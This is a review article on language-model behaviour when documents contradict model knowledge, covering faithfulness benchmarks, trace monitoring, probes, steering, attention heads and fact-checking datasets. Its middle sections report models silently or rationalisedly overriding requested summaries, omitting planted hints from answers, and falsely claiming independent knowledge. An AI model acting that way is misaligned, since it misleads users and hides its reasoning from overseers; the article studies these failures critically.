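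To test whether safety training was responsible, the researchers trained two versions of Llama-3.1 8B on the Tulu-3 data. For the second, they removed every example in which the assistant refused, warned or otherwise acted out of caution, and repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of data the same. After DPO, the gap on safety documents was 40.4 points with the full data and 32.9 without the safety examples. The gap on capability documents rose from 20.8 to 25.0 points when the safety examples were removed.

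Zahraei and colleagues call safety supervision "a primary driver" of unfaithfulness in safety-related domains, but their results support a weaker claim. Removing the safety examples eliminated less than a fifth of the safety gap, even though it lowered the model's average score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4. Without those examples, DPO still raised the overall gap from 8.7 to 20.2 points. Most of the effect must come from something else in the data or the training method.

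The paper suggests one possible explanation, that preference data mark faithful summaries of harmful claims as the rejected response. The researchers tested this with Tulu-3's reward model, which scores responses according to such preferences. It scored the faithful response higher in 78.6% of safety comparisons and 97.4% of subjective ones, so the explanation doesn't account for most of the safety results. It fits plain factual falsehoods better, since the reward model scored the faithful response higher in only 23.1% of those comparisons.

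### Attempts to close the gap

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to report only what the document states and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement. This raised GPT-4o's faithfulness on opposing documents from 78.6% to 96.1% and Claude's from 66.7% to 75.5%. Even with this instruction, when given a document claiming that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose, GPT-4o reported that the study had refuted the claim.

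The instruction lowered faithfulness in four of the 15 models tested. Gemma-3 12B had often restated stereotypes and added a separate note of disagreement. The instruction was meant to prevent hidden corrections, but it also ruled out these open notes, and the model's faithfulness on documents containing stereotypes fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

Changing the preference data worked better. The researchers repeated only the DPO stage for Tulu-3 8B, using 1,119 pairs in which the preferred response was a faithful summary of an opposing document. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not measure whether the model became less safe or less capable.

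*SFAD* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A small model trained on examples of conflict between text and memory still relied heavily on its memory after supervised fine-tuning, but less so after DPO. DPO can therefore make a model rely more or less on its sources, depending on which responses are marked as preferred in the training data.

### The case against repeating a dangerous falsehood

Suppose a parent asks for a summary of the document about infant sleep. A faithful one-sentence summary would be that a large study found infants should sleep on their stomachs. This advice is dangerous and appears to have scientific support, so summarizing it without a warning could reasonably count as a failure, even though the summary is faithful. The FaithGap scores it the same as a summary with a warning.

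The study also did not exist, because the researchers had invented the documents. Claude was right when it described one of them as fabricated, although it failed the task as the researchers had defined it.

Other researchers also worry about models always following the source. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues accept that models should generally follow the supplied text in medicine, but ask what a model should do when that text contradicts its prior knowledge or safety rules. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that blindly following the context can be particularly harmful when a model evaluates other models' work.

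Zahraei and colleagues reply that their standard applies only to requests to report a source, not to requests for advice, such as whether to drink bleach. A report with a separate disclaimer still counts as faithful, so a model can always report the claim and warn the reader.

This answers the objection in principle, but the experiment did little to encourage such responses. The prompt asked for one sentence and did not mention notes. Gemma-3 27B added a separate disclaimer to 24.4% of its summaries of opposing safety documents and Claude to about 4%, while Tulu-3 70B added none. A fairer test would tell models that they may add a note, and would score a report of a dangerous claim higher if it included a warning.

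### Whether traces disclose how the model settled the conflict

A model that changes a source might at least reveal the change in its reasoning trace. On opposing documents, 65.1% of Claude's traces were rationalised overrides, and the share was 96.7% for stereotypes. GPT-4o's most common failure was the silent override, at 13.4% of its traces. DeepSeek-V3 reasoned faithfully in 81.3% of its traces.

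Zahraei and colleagues consider Claude's pattern the most dangerous in practice, because the trace looks responsible while the model judges the document instead of reporting it. But a trace that calls a document misinformation and gives that as the reason for not reporting it shows how the model settled the conflict, and anyone who knows that the user asked for a summary can see the error. GPT-4o's silent overrides are harder for a monitor to detect, because nothing in the trace indicates a change.

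The researchers found almost no traces (at most 0.4% for any model) that contained a stated plan to summarize faithfully followed by an unfaithful summary. This is only mildly reassuring, because they told the judge to label the reasoning without considering whether the summary was faithful, yet this category depends on comparing the reasoning with the summary. Human annotators checked the output labels, but the paper reports no similar check of the reasoning labels.

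Traces often disclose things that answers leave out, as in the planted-hint experiment described earlier. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took the 10,506 cases from that experiment in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, and sorted them by where keywords related to the hint appeared:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
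| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Where the keywords appeared depended on the type of hint. When a professor supposedly favoured the answer, 58.8% of cases had them in both places. When the hint was improperly obtained information, such as a leaked answer key, 62.7% had them only in the reasoning. Across models, the reasoning-only rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

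These figures count keyword mentions, which are weaker evidence than admissions because a model can use keywords such as "source" and "pattern" without acknowledging a hint. Some models would also have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint. Still, keyword errors alone are unlikely to explain why mentions found only in the reasoning outnumber those found only in the answer by more than 100 to 1.

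*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar difference without planted hints. For nearly all of the 99 topics that DeepSeek-R1 censored most often, such as the Hong Kong protests, the trace contained more question-related words than the answer did. A longer text has more room for such words, so adjusting for length would make the comparison stronger.

Results are less clear when a document conflicts with the model's memory. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models 200 questions with a false source, varying the instructions so that a model sometimes followed the source and sometimes resisted it. This produced 71 pairs of traces in which the same model reached opposite answers to the same question. These pairs had a similarity score of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs that reached the same answer and 0.140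 for unrelated traces.

In one pair, the false source described Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, as a politician. Claude mentioned his astronomy, the comet he helped discover and his guitar teaching in both traces. In one, it then suggested that another Tsutomu Seki might be a politician, and in the other it rejected the claim. Jeripity Venkata concludes that monitors should track expressions of confidence rather than the argument in a trace. On obscure subjects, models that reported lower confidence were more likely to follow the false source.

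The similarity scores don't show that the traces left out the reason for the decision. Before comparing the traces, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which are where a model would disclose which source it relied on. The remaining text was mostly background about the subject, which has little reason to change with the answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its answer, but that finding is based on 12 pairs.

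In a few traces, the model misstated where its answer came from. After a source placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, but no such village exists. Jeripity Venkata's search flagged such claims of independent knowledge in 15.2% of Llama's responses that followed the false source and 3.6–6.2% of the other models'. About 40% of the flagged cases were false alarms, so the true rates are lower.

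A trace can also influence the answer without revealing which source the model will follow. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026) had models write a trace from one version of a passage, then replaced the passage with a version that supported a different answer. In one set-up, the model continued from its own stored reasoning. In the other, it received the question, the old trace and the new passage, in that order, as a fresh request. On HotpotQA questions, gpt-oss-20b followed the new passage 24.0% of the time in the first set-up and 78.0% in the second.

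When the trace and the passage agreed, deleting the trace lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in both set-ups. A test that only removes the trace would therefore have shown no difference between the set-ups, although models resolved conflicts very differently in each. The order of the material accounted for most of this difference in two of the three models tested. Telling a model to verify the old trace had little effect, but when it was allowed to reason again, it followed the new passage in most conflicts.

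Researchers can require a model to state how it settled a conflict instead of inferring it themselves. The prompt in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) tells the model to assess each retrieved document, choose one label for the type of conflict, and then write an answer that follows from that label. If the label is misinformation, for instance, the answer must correct the false claim using the more credible documents. A reader can check whether the answer matches the label, though a match doesn't prove that the model used the label to reach its answer.

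## Measurements inside the model during a conflict

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether a model missed a conflict or detected it and resolved it badly. Some researchers try to tell these cases apart by examining the numbers the model computes while producing its answer.

### Hidden states, probes and steering

A language model splits its input into tokens and represents each one as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to every list:

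new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward part processes each token separately and can store facts. A token's hidden state is the list of numbers that represents it at a given layer. The last token's hidden state matters most here, because the model predicts the next token from it.

Researchers use three main tools to study hidden states:

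- A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and uses it to guess something about the input, such as whether it contains a contradiction.
- Activation patching copies internal values from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) applies it to program code that contains conflicting clues about what the code means.
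- Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state while the model is running, to push its output in a chosen direction.

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains some information, but the model may not use it. Patching and steering change the computation, so they can show that a particular part of it affects the answer.

### What the probes detect

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* pairs each item in its ContextConflict dataset with a consistent version, made by removing evidence until the rest agreed. For an ambiguous name, for example, the researchers kept only the documents about one person. They trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1 8B and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random conflicting input above a random consistent one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

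For most types of conflict, the AUC exceeded 0.85 in the middle and late layers. Temporal and ambiguity conflicts became detectable earliest, followed by inferential conflicts and misinformation. Perspective conflicts were easiest to detect in the middle layers. The results for gpt-oss-20b were similar.

Llama answered temporal questions least accurately, even though temporal conflicts were among the first to appear in its hidden states. A model can apparently represent a conflict internally and still resolve it poorly.

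The way the researchers made the consistent versions weakens this conclusion. Temporal items average 2.26 documents, so removing the conflicting ones often leaves only one. A probe could then separate the two versions by their length or number of documents. A better comparison would remove an equally long document that contradicts nothing. These differences probably don't explain the whole result, though, because the AUC stayed near chance for news articles from outlets with different political leanings, where the researchers had also removed articles.

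The researchers attribute the probes' poor result on news articles to the number of reasoning steps needed to find the conflict. The articles disagree in emphasis and choice of facts, whereas the short statements on which the probes did well openly affirm or deny the same claim. But the researchers also classify 93.5% of the temporal conflicts as requiring several steps, and the probes detected temporal conflicts earliest. Explicit dates may make these conflicts easier to detect.

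*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) found a similarly clear signal in models that reason about images as well as text. Its linear probes reached AUCs of 0.932–0.988, and more complex probes did no better. Since a linear probe takes little compute, a system could use one to detect conflicts while the model is writing.

ContextConflict also measured how hidden states vary across inputs. It compared conflicting and consistent inputs by the share of total variation that lies along the ten directions with the most variation. Temporal conflicts concentrated the variation in fewer directions, while ambiguity and granularity conflicts spread it out. Inferential conflicts and misinformation made little difference. The paper suggests that a temporal conflict reduces to a single question of order, while an ambiguous name brings up several meanings at once. That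 is plausible, but the consistent versions of ambiguous items also cover fewer people, so the variety of the text alone could produce the same pattern.

### Steering towards a balance of documents

The same researchers used hidden states to study the preference for early documents described earlier. They computed a steering direction as follows:

1. Give the model each document separately, record the last token's hidden state each time, and average these states to get a neutral centre, μ.
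2. Give the model all the documents together and record the combined state, c.
3. Average both over a calibration set containing 20% of the data, subtract the average c from the average μ, and scale the result to length 1. This is the steering direction, u.
4. On the remaining questions, replace each hidden state h with h + αu, where α sets the strength (1 in the main tests).

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. Document A alone gives (4, 0) and document B alone gives (0, 4), so the centre is (2, 2). If both documents together give (3, 1), the combined state leans towards A. The steering direction is (−0.71, 0.71), and adding it gives (2.29, 1.71), which is closer to the centre. In the real models, the combined state leaned towards the first document across all layers.

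The table shows results for Llama-3.1 8B. Context-Aware Steering (CAS) is a rival method that increases the model's reliance on the context as a whole. The last column gives the share of statements that the evidence supports, without steering and with steering towards the centre.

| Conflict | Accuracy, no steering | Steered towards the centre | CAS | Supported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential | 24.8% | 37.0% | 34.2% | 61.6%, 59.4% |
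| Misinformation | 27.5% | 35.4% | 31.8% | 68.2%, 66.9% |
| Temporal | 19.5% | 38.7% | 34.7% | 53.7%, 49.0% |

Accuracy on temporal questions rose by 19.2 points, while the share of supported statements fell by 4.7 points. The researchers suggest that the steered model combines more evidence and so makes statements that no document literally contains. On tasks that called for a balanced summary, steering made Llama's responses more balanced and better supported. The benefit was less consistent in gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy rose by 10.0 points on inferential questions but only 0.9 on temporal ones.

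Shifting the hidden state along this direction nearly doubled Llama's accuracy on temporal questions. If the lean towards the first document were only a by-product, the shift should have made little difference. These gains are therefore stronger evidence that the lean influences the answer than the lean alone.

Something other than correcting the order bias may explain the gains. A prompt with one document differs from a prompt with several in length as well as balance, so the steering direction may capture both differences. CAS, which doesn't target the order of documents, still raised temporal accuracy by 15.2 points.

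The experiment also does not support the researchers' description of the bias as an "inherent architectural preference". A trained model's hidden states depend on both its architecture and its training data. Steering could work equally well on a model that had learned to favour early text by training on news articles that put the main point first. To separate the two causes, researchers could train the same architecture on texts with the important information in different places. Llama2-7B, which has a broadly similar architecture to Llama-3.1 8B, favoured the later passage in Xie and colleagues' experiment, so architecture alone probably does not explain the bias.

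*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) uses a similar method for conflicts between context and memory. It compares a question alone with the same question after a conflicting passage, and finds the layer where the average hidden states differ most in direction. The difference between those averages gives a steering direction for shifting the model between remembered answers and answers from the passage.

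### Memory heads and context heads

Each attention layer has several heads, and each head selects which tokens to draw on and what information to take from them. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* that some heads retrieve answers from memory while others retrieve them from the context. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, and GPT-J, using prompts like "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They kept only questions the model could answer correctly from memory.

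First, they blocked the last token's access to different parts of the prompt. When the model was going to answer "Paris", blocking "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, but blocking the first "France" made it less likely. The model was apparently using the subject of the false sentence to recall the true answer.

They then scored individual heads by a form of patching. They ran the model on the original prompt, and again with "Rome" replaced by a placeholder. In a third run on the original prompt, they took one head's output from the placeholder run and held every other head at its original value. The head's score as a context head was the resulting fall in the probability gap between the two answers:

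score = [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] before patching − [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] after patching

A high score means the head pushes the model toward the answer in the context. A similar procedure identifies memory heads. Across eight models, removing heads that worked against memory, by setting their outputs to zero, raised the average share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing heads that worked against the context raised the share of answers from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

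Jin and colleagues found the heads using tests on capitals, and the method worked less well on some other subjects. On questions about continents, it raised GPT-2 XL's share of remembered answers only from 41.5% to 53.1%. The researchers also warn that the heads may have other functions, and they did not test what else the model loses without them.

### Heads that change roles

Jin and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of head might be mutually exclusive. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this by presenting the same kind of false answer in a single sentence or a fluent passage. They found the four heads in Gemma-2b whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer in the single-sentence version, then removed the same heads in the passage version.

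| Head (layer, number) | Change in probability, single sentence | Change in probability, fluent passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

For two of the four heads, the effect reversed. Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", although a head whose removal makes the model rely more on the context would be a memory head by the earlier definition. Jeripity Venkata uses the two labels for a head's dominant function. Even "dominant" may be too strong for heads whose effect reverses when only the presentation of the falsehood changes.

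Removing more heads at once can also weaken the effect. With fluent passages, the probability of the remembered answer was 0.03 in the unaltered model, 0.12 after removing the most helpful head, 0.24 after removing three, and 0.14 after removing ten. Each head receives the output of earlier layers, so removing an early head can change what a later one does.

Li and colleagues show how this can happen in a simplified two-layer model that has learned both to recall facts and to copy words from its input. A single head in the second layer can do both jobs. It gives the remembered answer when

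exp(C₂) × C₄ > exp(C₁) × C₃

and copies from the context when the inequality is reversed. C₂ and C₁ set how much attention the head pays to the subject of the question and to the word it could copy. C₄ and C₃ set how strongly it then writes each answer. Copying also depends on a head in the first layer that marks which word to copy. If an experimenter removes that earlier head, the second-layer head switches to recalling facts, so removing it as well destroys the remembered answer that the experimenter wanted.

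Their remedy, JuICE, runs the model twice. The first run is unaltered and records the outputs of selected heads. The second adds scaled copies of those outputs, so that changes to early heads don't distort the adjustments to later ones. The method uses only heads that helped across several types of conflict. When fluent passages contradicted what it remembered, Gemma-2b gave the correct remembered answer 0.2% of the time on average without intervention, 42.4% with Jin and colleagues' method, and 73.4% with JuICE. Heads can therefore be useful for controlling a model even if they don't have fixed "memory" or "context" roles.

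### Reading the answer layer by layer

The logit lens shows at which layer one answer begins to dominate. It applies the model's final prediction step to the hidden state at an earlier layer, which gives the word probabilities the model would output if it stopped there. Fouilhé and colleagues used it to compare the probabilities of the remembered capital and the false one at each layer. In every model family they tested, the two probabilities separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that the heads with opposing effects are mostly in the middle and late layers.

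Shen and colleagues did a similar layer-by-layer reading of Llama-3.1 8B for LoFa, their benchmark of fallacious arguments. They chose two cases in which an argument changed the model's answer from right to wrong. Its answer for the most abundant element in the Earth's crust changed from oxygen to silicon, and its answer for the host of the 2022 World Cup changed from Qatar to Brazil. The words decoded from layers 0–19 had no clear relation to the answer. Those from layers 20–25 included "None" and "neither", and the wrong answer dominated in later layers.

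Shen and colleagues interpret the middle stage as a "cognitive void" in which the model can't reconcile its memory with the argument. Two selected failures illustrate this idea without establishing it. "None" might also appear when the model answers a multiple-choice question with no conflict. The logit lens is also less reliable at earlier layers, because their hidden states may not yet be in a form that the final prediction step can decode.

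### Uncertainty over the course of a trace

All these methods need access to a model's internal values, which developers of closed models don't provide. The evidence therefore comes mainly from small open-weight models. Li and colleagues analysed heads mainly in a model with about two billion parameters, and the ContextConflict study steered no model larger than 20 billion. The head experiments also used short factual answers, so they don't show how a model settles a conflict while reasoning for thousands of tokens.

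Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, avoid the need for hidden states by using the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. This allowed them to include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although those models reveal only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The tasks were in mathematics, science and programming, not conflicting evidence. The study describes two ways in which reasoning can fail:

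- In committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early. The first part of the trace predicts failure better than the whole trace does, because later tokens add mostly noise.
- In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on a path, and the whole trace is the best predictor.

The test uses five measures of uncertainty. One is entropy, −Σ p log p, which is high when many next tokens are plausible. Another is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. The researchers calculated the average and maximum of each measure over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and over the full trace. A simple classifier then used these figures to predict whether the final answer was wrong. They scored it with PR-AUC, which measures how well it picks out the failures. Random guessing scores about the same as the failure rate. The key quantity is

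Δ(T) = PR-AUC from the first T tokens − PR-AUC from the full trace

A clear enough positive value at some T indicates committed failure, and the T with the highest score is the commitment point. For Gemma4-31B on programming problems, the score was 0.430 with the first 256 tokens and 0.374 with the full trace. For Llama-3.1 8B on competition mathematics, the score rose from 0.76 with 128 tokens to 0.82 with the full trace, which indicates persistent uncertainty.

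Thoria and colleagues tested 23 configurations, mostly combinations of a model and a dataset, and classified 14 as committed and nine as persistent. They report that the framework's predictions held in 20 of the 23. But a configuration counts as committed only if Δ is positive, so the prediction of a positive Δ was bound to hold in all 14 committed cases. Of the nine persistent cases, which are more informative, six had a negative Δ, as predicted, and three had a very slightly positive one.

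The average advantage of the early tokens in the committed cases was only 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.005 to 0.020. This may be an overestimate, because the researchers picked the best of several starting lengths, and the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. The labels also describe whole configurations, so they don't show whether a particular wrong answer came from an early commitment.

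The researchers tested whether agreement between repeated attempts predicts failure, using 15 attempts per question on a graduate-level science test with one committed configuration and two persistent ones. Agreement predicted failure much better than token uncertainty in all three, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78 against 0.42. Combining the two raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045. If committed failure is real, a model should often repeat the same wrong answer, which would make agreement a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Agreement still worked well in the committed configuration, which suggests that many failures there were not repetitions of one fixed mistake.

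## Tests on real disagreements: search results, fact-checking verdicts and deployed assistants

Researchers created most of the conflicts described so far. When real sources disagree, someone has to work out afterwards which statement is false, and sometimes nobody can. Tests on real disagreements are therefore harder to score, but they are closer to what users encounter.

### How often sources contradict each other

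Many question-answering and fact-checking datasets take their evidence from Wikipedia. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) estimated how many of Wikipedia's facts contradict another fact elsewhere in the encyclopedia. Their program, CLAIRE, uses a language model to search Wikipedia repeatedly for passages that conflict with a given statement. It flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts from the English edition, and a manual check confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3% of the 700.

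The researchers call 3.3% a lower bound because CLAIRE surely misses some contradictions. But "at least 3.3%" is a little too firm, since the 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0% and sampling error alone could account for half the figure.

In one example, a table in the article on the French title Duke of Châtellerault gives 1492 as the year the title was created. The article's text gives 1515, and another article shows that the first duke was born in 1492.

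Semnani and colleagues assembled WikiCollide to study such cases. It contains 955 facts that annotators labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the rest of Wikipedia. The 331 inconsistent facts make up a much higher share than in Wikipedia itself, because the researchers first filtered for likely contradictions. Of these 331 inconsistencies, 54.7% are numerical, and 23.0% involve numbers that differ by exactly one, often years. Another 10.6% come from different definitions of the same term and could equally be called ambiguities.

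Contradictions in Wikipedia also affect the gold labels of datasets built on it. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset, 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" conflict with another Wikipedia passage. An annotator who had found that passage first could have labelled the claim "refuted".

If an answer draws on ten random facts, and each independently has a 3.3% chance of being contradicted somewhere, there is about a 28% chance that at least one is contradicted. But the model encounters the conflict only if the search returns both passages, and the contradicting passage may be in an article that nobody would think to retrieve. These figures are therefore compatible with Augenstein's report that conflicts are rare in retrieved text.

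Finding contradictions automatically is still difficult. On WikiCollide's test set, CLAIRE without human help had an AUC of 0.751, where 0.5 is chance. The systems often confused people or things with the same name, and CLAIRE sometimes treated two people's differing beliefs as a contradiction between facts.

### Search results: too few views and too many

CONFLICTS, a dataset that Cattan and colleagues built from Google results, tests what models do when search results disagree. It contains 458 queries, with an average of 9.2 search results each. Two annotators independently sorted each case into one of the five conflict categories described earlier, discussed any differences, and passed the result to a third for review. They found no conflict in 161 cases, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in five. The researchers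 took the queries from datasets known to produce disagreement, so these numbers don't show how often each type occurs in ordinary searches.

The researchers scored each response in three ways. Factual grounding is the share of factual sentences that the cited search results support. Answer recall, which applies only to questions with a single right answer, is the share of responses that contain it. Expected behaviour is the share of responses that handle the disagreement as its category requires. With a plain prompt, the models they tested scored 90.5–98.5% on grounding and 87.3–92.1% on recall, but only 59.4–68.3% on expected behaviour.

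The best model on that last measure was Gemini 2.5 Flash in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering. Its results by category were very uneven:

| Category | Plain prompt | Model first predicts the category | Model is given the right category |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
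| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

On conflicting opinions, the model behaved as expected in only 36.2% of cases. The score doubled when the model first had to name the type of conflict, even though Gemini 2.5 Flash named it correctly only 65.3% of the time across the dataset. Recognising the disagreement may therefore be only part of the difficulty. The plain prompt has no instruction to describe both sides neutrally, so in some failures the model probably detected the disagreement but didn't report it. A label such as "conflicting opinions" makes it clearer that a neutral account is expected.

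Cattan and colleagues then read 40 randomly chosen failures by hand. On conflicting opinions, the model gave only one view or strongly favoured one of several. On complementary information, it usually gave one correct answer and left out the others. For example, one response to "Who has the biggest airport?" named only King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia, the largest by area, and omitted Atlanta's, which has the most passengers.

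When there was no conflict, or when some pages were merely out of date, the model often made the opposite mistake by expressing doubt or listing several possible answers. For example, when asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, it gave 258 as of May 2022 and added that other sources had "over 260". A newer page in the results gave 279 as of March 2024.

The paper doesn't report how many of the 40 failures were of each kind, but the category scores allow an estimate. The model failed on about 145 of the 458 queries, and about 73 of those involved conflicting opinions. A random sample of 40 failures would contain roughly 20 on conflicting opinions, ten where there was no conflict, and five in each of the other two rows of the table. The description of one-sided answers therefore has reasonable support, but the descriptions of failures on complementary and outdated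 information probably depend on a handful of cases each.

The two mistakes are opposites, so telling a model to mention disagreement more often would reduce one and probably increase the other. The table gives slight evidence of this. Asking the model to predict the category helped greatly with conflicting opinions but lowered the score by 3.7 points where there was no conflict. Asking it to name the category and answer in a single step lowered the no-conflict score by 7.4 points.

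An LLM judge, also Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided whether each response showed the expected behaviour. It agreed with human judgement on 89 of 100 examples. Errors at that rate could change the order of models that scored a few points apart, but they can't explain a gap of more than 40 points between categories.

### Why the conflicting-evidence verdict defeats fact-checking systems

A fact-checking system has to reduce disagreement in the evidence to a single label. Systems have done very badly for years on AVeriTeC's fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

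The usual measure for one verdict is F1, which combines precision (how often the system is right when it returns the verdict) with recall (how many of the claims that deserve the verdict receive it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 60 claims deserve the verdict and a system returns it 20 times, five of them correctly. Its precision is 25%, its recall is 8.3%, and its F1 is 0.125.

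*AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports an F1 near zero on the "conflicting evidence" verdict for every pipeline tested. A separate classifier trained only to detect such claims also failed to learn the task, even in a version that gave extra weight to the rare examples. The models in *Evidence-backed Fact Checking using RAG and Few-Shot In-Context Learning with LLMs* (2024) struggled with these claims too, and one of them, Mixtral, often labelled them "refuted" or "supported". *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), which describes a competition on claims that include images, reports scores close to zero for every system on both conflicting and insufficient evidence.

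One reason is that this verdict is rare, applying to only 6.4% of the training claims, or about 195 examples. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* that its share of the test set fell from 6.3% in 2023 to 4.1% in 2024 and 1.7% in 2025. The 2025 set has 17 such claims among 1,000, so a system that never returns the verdict loses even less accuracy than on the earlier sets.

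The annotation procedure may help keep the mixed-evidence verdict rare. For the 2025 set, one annotator gathered evidence and chose a verdict, and a second chose a verdict from that evidence alone. If they disagreed, two more annotators repeated the process, and if those two also disagreed, the organisers discarded the claim. This makes the remaining labels more reliable. But annotators presumably disagree most about claims with mixed evidence, so the procedure probably removes more of them than of any other kind.

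In the 2025 text-only competition, a system got credit for a verdict only if it had also retrieved adequate evidence, which for a conflicting claim generally means evidence on both sides. A score near zero on one verdict can therefore come from poor searching, poor judgement or both. The winning system scored 33.17% over all verdicts, under strict limits on hardware and time.

### One label for two decisions

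In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared simple classifiers, language models and two leading competition systems on four fact-checking datasets. They point out a further problem with AVeriTeC's fourth verdict, which asks annotators to make two different decisions under one label: whether the evidence contradicts itself, and whether the claim uses true facts selectively.

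An example in Akhtar and colleagues' paper shows the difference. A US politician claimed in November 2020 that the country had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. According to the evidence, emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The gold label is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", but all three figures can be true at once, so a system that looked for sources contradicting each other would find none. It might reasonably answer "supported", since a fall over ten years followed by one rise is still a reduction.

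Usmanova and colleagues write that every model had an F1 below 0.18 on this verdict in AVeriTeC, but their detailed results contain two exceptions, DistilRoBERTa at 0.22 and Longformer at 0.19. The researchers trained these two small models on the dataset and gave them only the claim, without evidence, so the models must have learned which topics or phrasings tend to go with the label.

Random guessing scored 0.14. Only one of the four systems that saw retrieved evidence did better, with 0.18, and two scored zero. One of those two was Llama 70B with retrieved documents, which had the study's second-highest accuracy on AVeriTeC, 70.8%. The other had won the 2025 competition.

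The researchers also asked how many apparent errors were really errors. They took 40 wrong verdicts from across the four datasets, and two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, independently sorted them into three groups:

- A model error, where the gold label is clear and the system got it wrong.
- An annotation mistake, where the gold label itself seems wrong. In one case, the label for a claim about a company's lobbying was "conflicting", but the evidence contained only one side. The system had answered "refuted".
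- A debatable case, where the guidelines don't settle the matter. In AVeriTeC these were mostly claims on the border between "conflicting" and "refuted", such as a false claim with some partial support.

Both models put 38% of the cases in the second or third group, and their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.55). Elsewhere the paper states that annotation problems account for most failures on all the datasets, which doesn't fit the 38%. That figure comes from 40 cases spread over four datasets, with no human check, so it can't be used as an error rate for any single dataset. It still casts doubt on small differences in accuracy between systems, and Usmanova and colleagues advise against trusting gaps of less than about five points.

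### Cherry-pick override

Poor retrieval could explain many of these failures, and models are more accurate when given the annotated evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) eliminated the retrieval step by giving models the evidence AVeriTeC's annotators had collected and asking only for the verdict. The test has 285 claims: 150 with the gold label "conflicting", 35 with "not enough evidence", 50 with "supported" and 50 with "refuted".

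Xu uses the term cherry-pick override for a response that picks one side when the gold label is "conflicting". The rate is

(conflicting claims that the model labels "supported" or "refuted") / (all conflicting claims)

Overcommitment is the broader term, which also covers picking a side when the gold label is "not enough evidence". Xu measured both of them on AVeriTeC and VitaminC-Mixed. The conflicts in VitaminC-Mixed are artificial, since each joins a supporting and a refuting sentence from different versions of a Wikipedia article.

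| Model | AVeriTeC, conflicting | AVeriTeC, not enough evidence | VitaminC-Mixed, conflicting | VitaminC-Mixed, not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 24.0% | 44.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |

The prompt encouraged the models to use the "conflicting" label, with a list of four situations that call for it, three examples, and an instruction not to reduce such cases to "refuted". When Xu replaced this guidance with a short neutral description of each verdict, the override rate on AVeriTeC rose to between 59.3% and 64.4%.

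Xu therefore calls the rates in the table conservative. But the longer prompt also explains AVeriTeC's unusual definition of "conflicting", which includes claims that are true but misleading. The short description leaves that out. Part of the increase probably comes from explaining the label, and the figures near 60% are a weaker measure of how models handle disagreement than the rates in the table.

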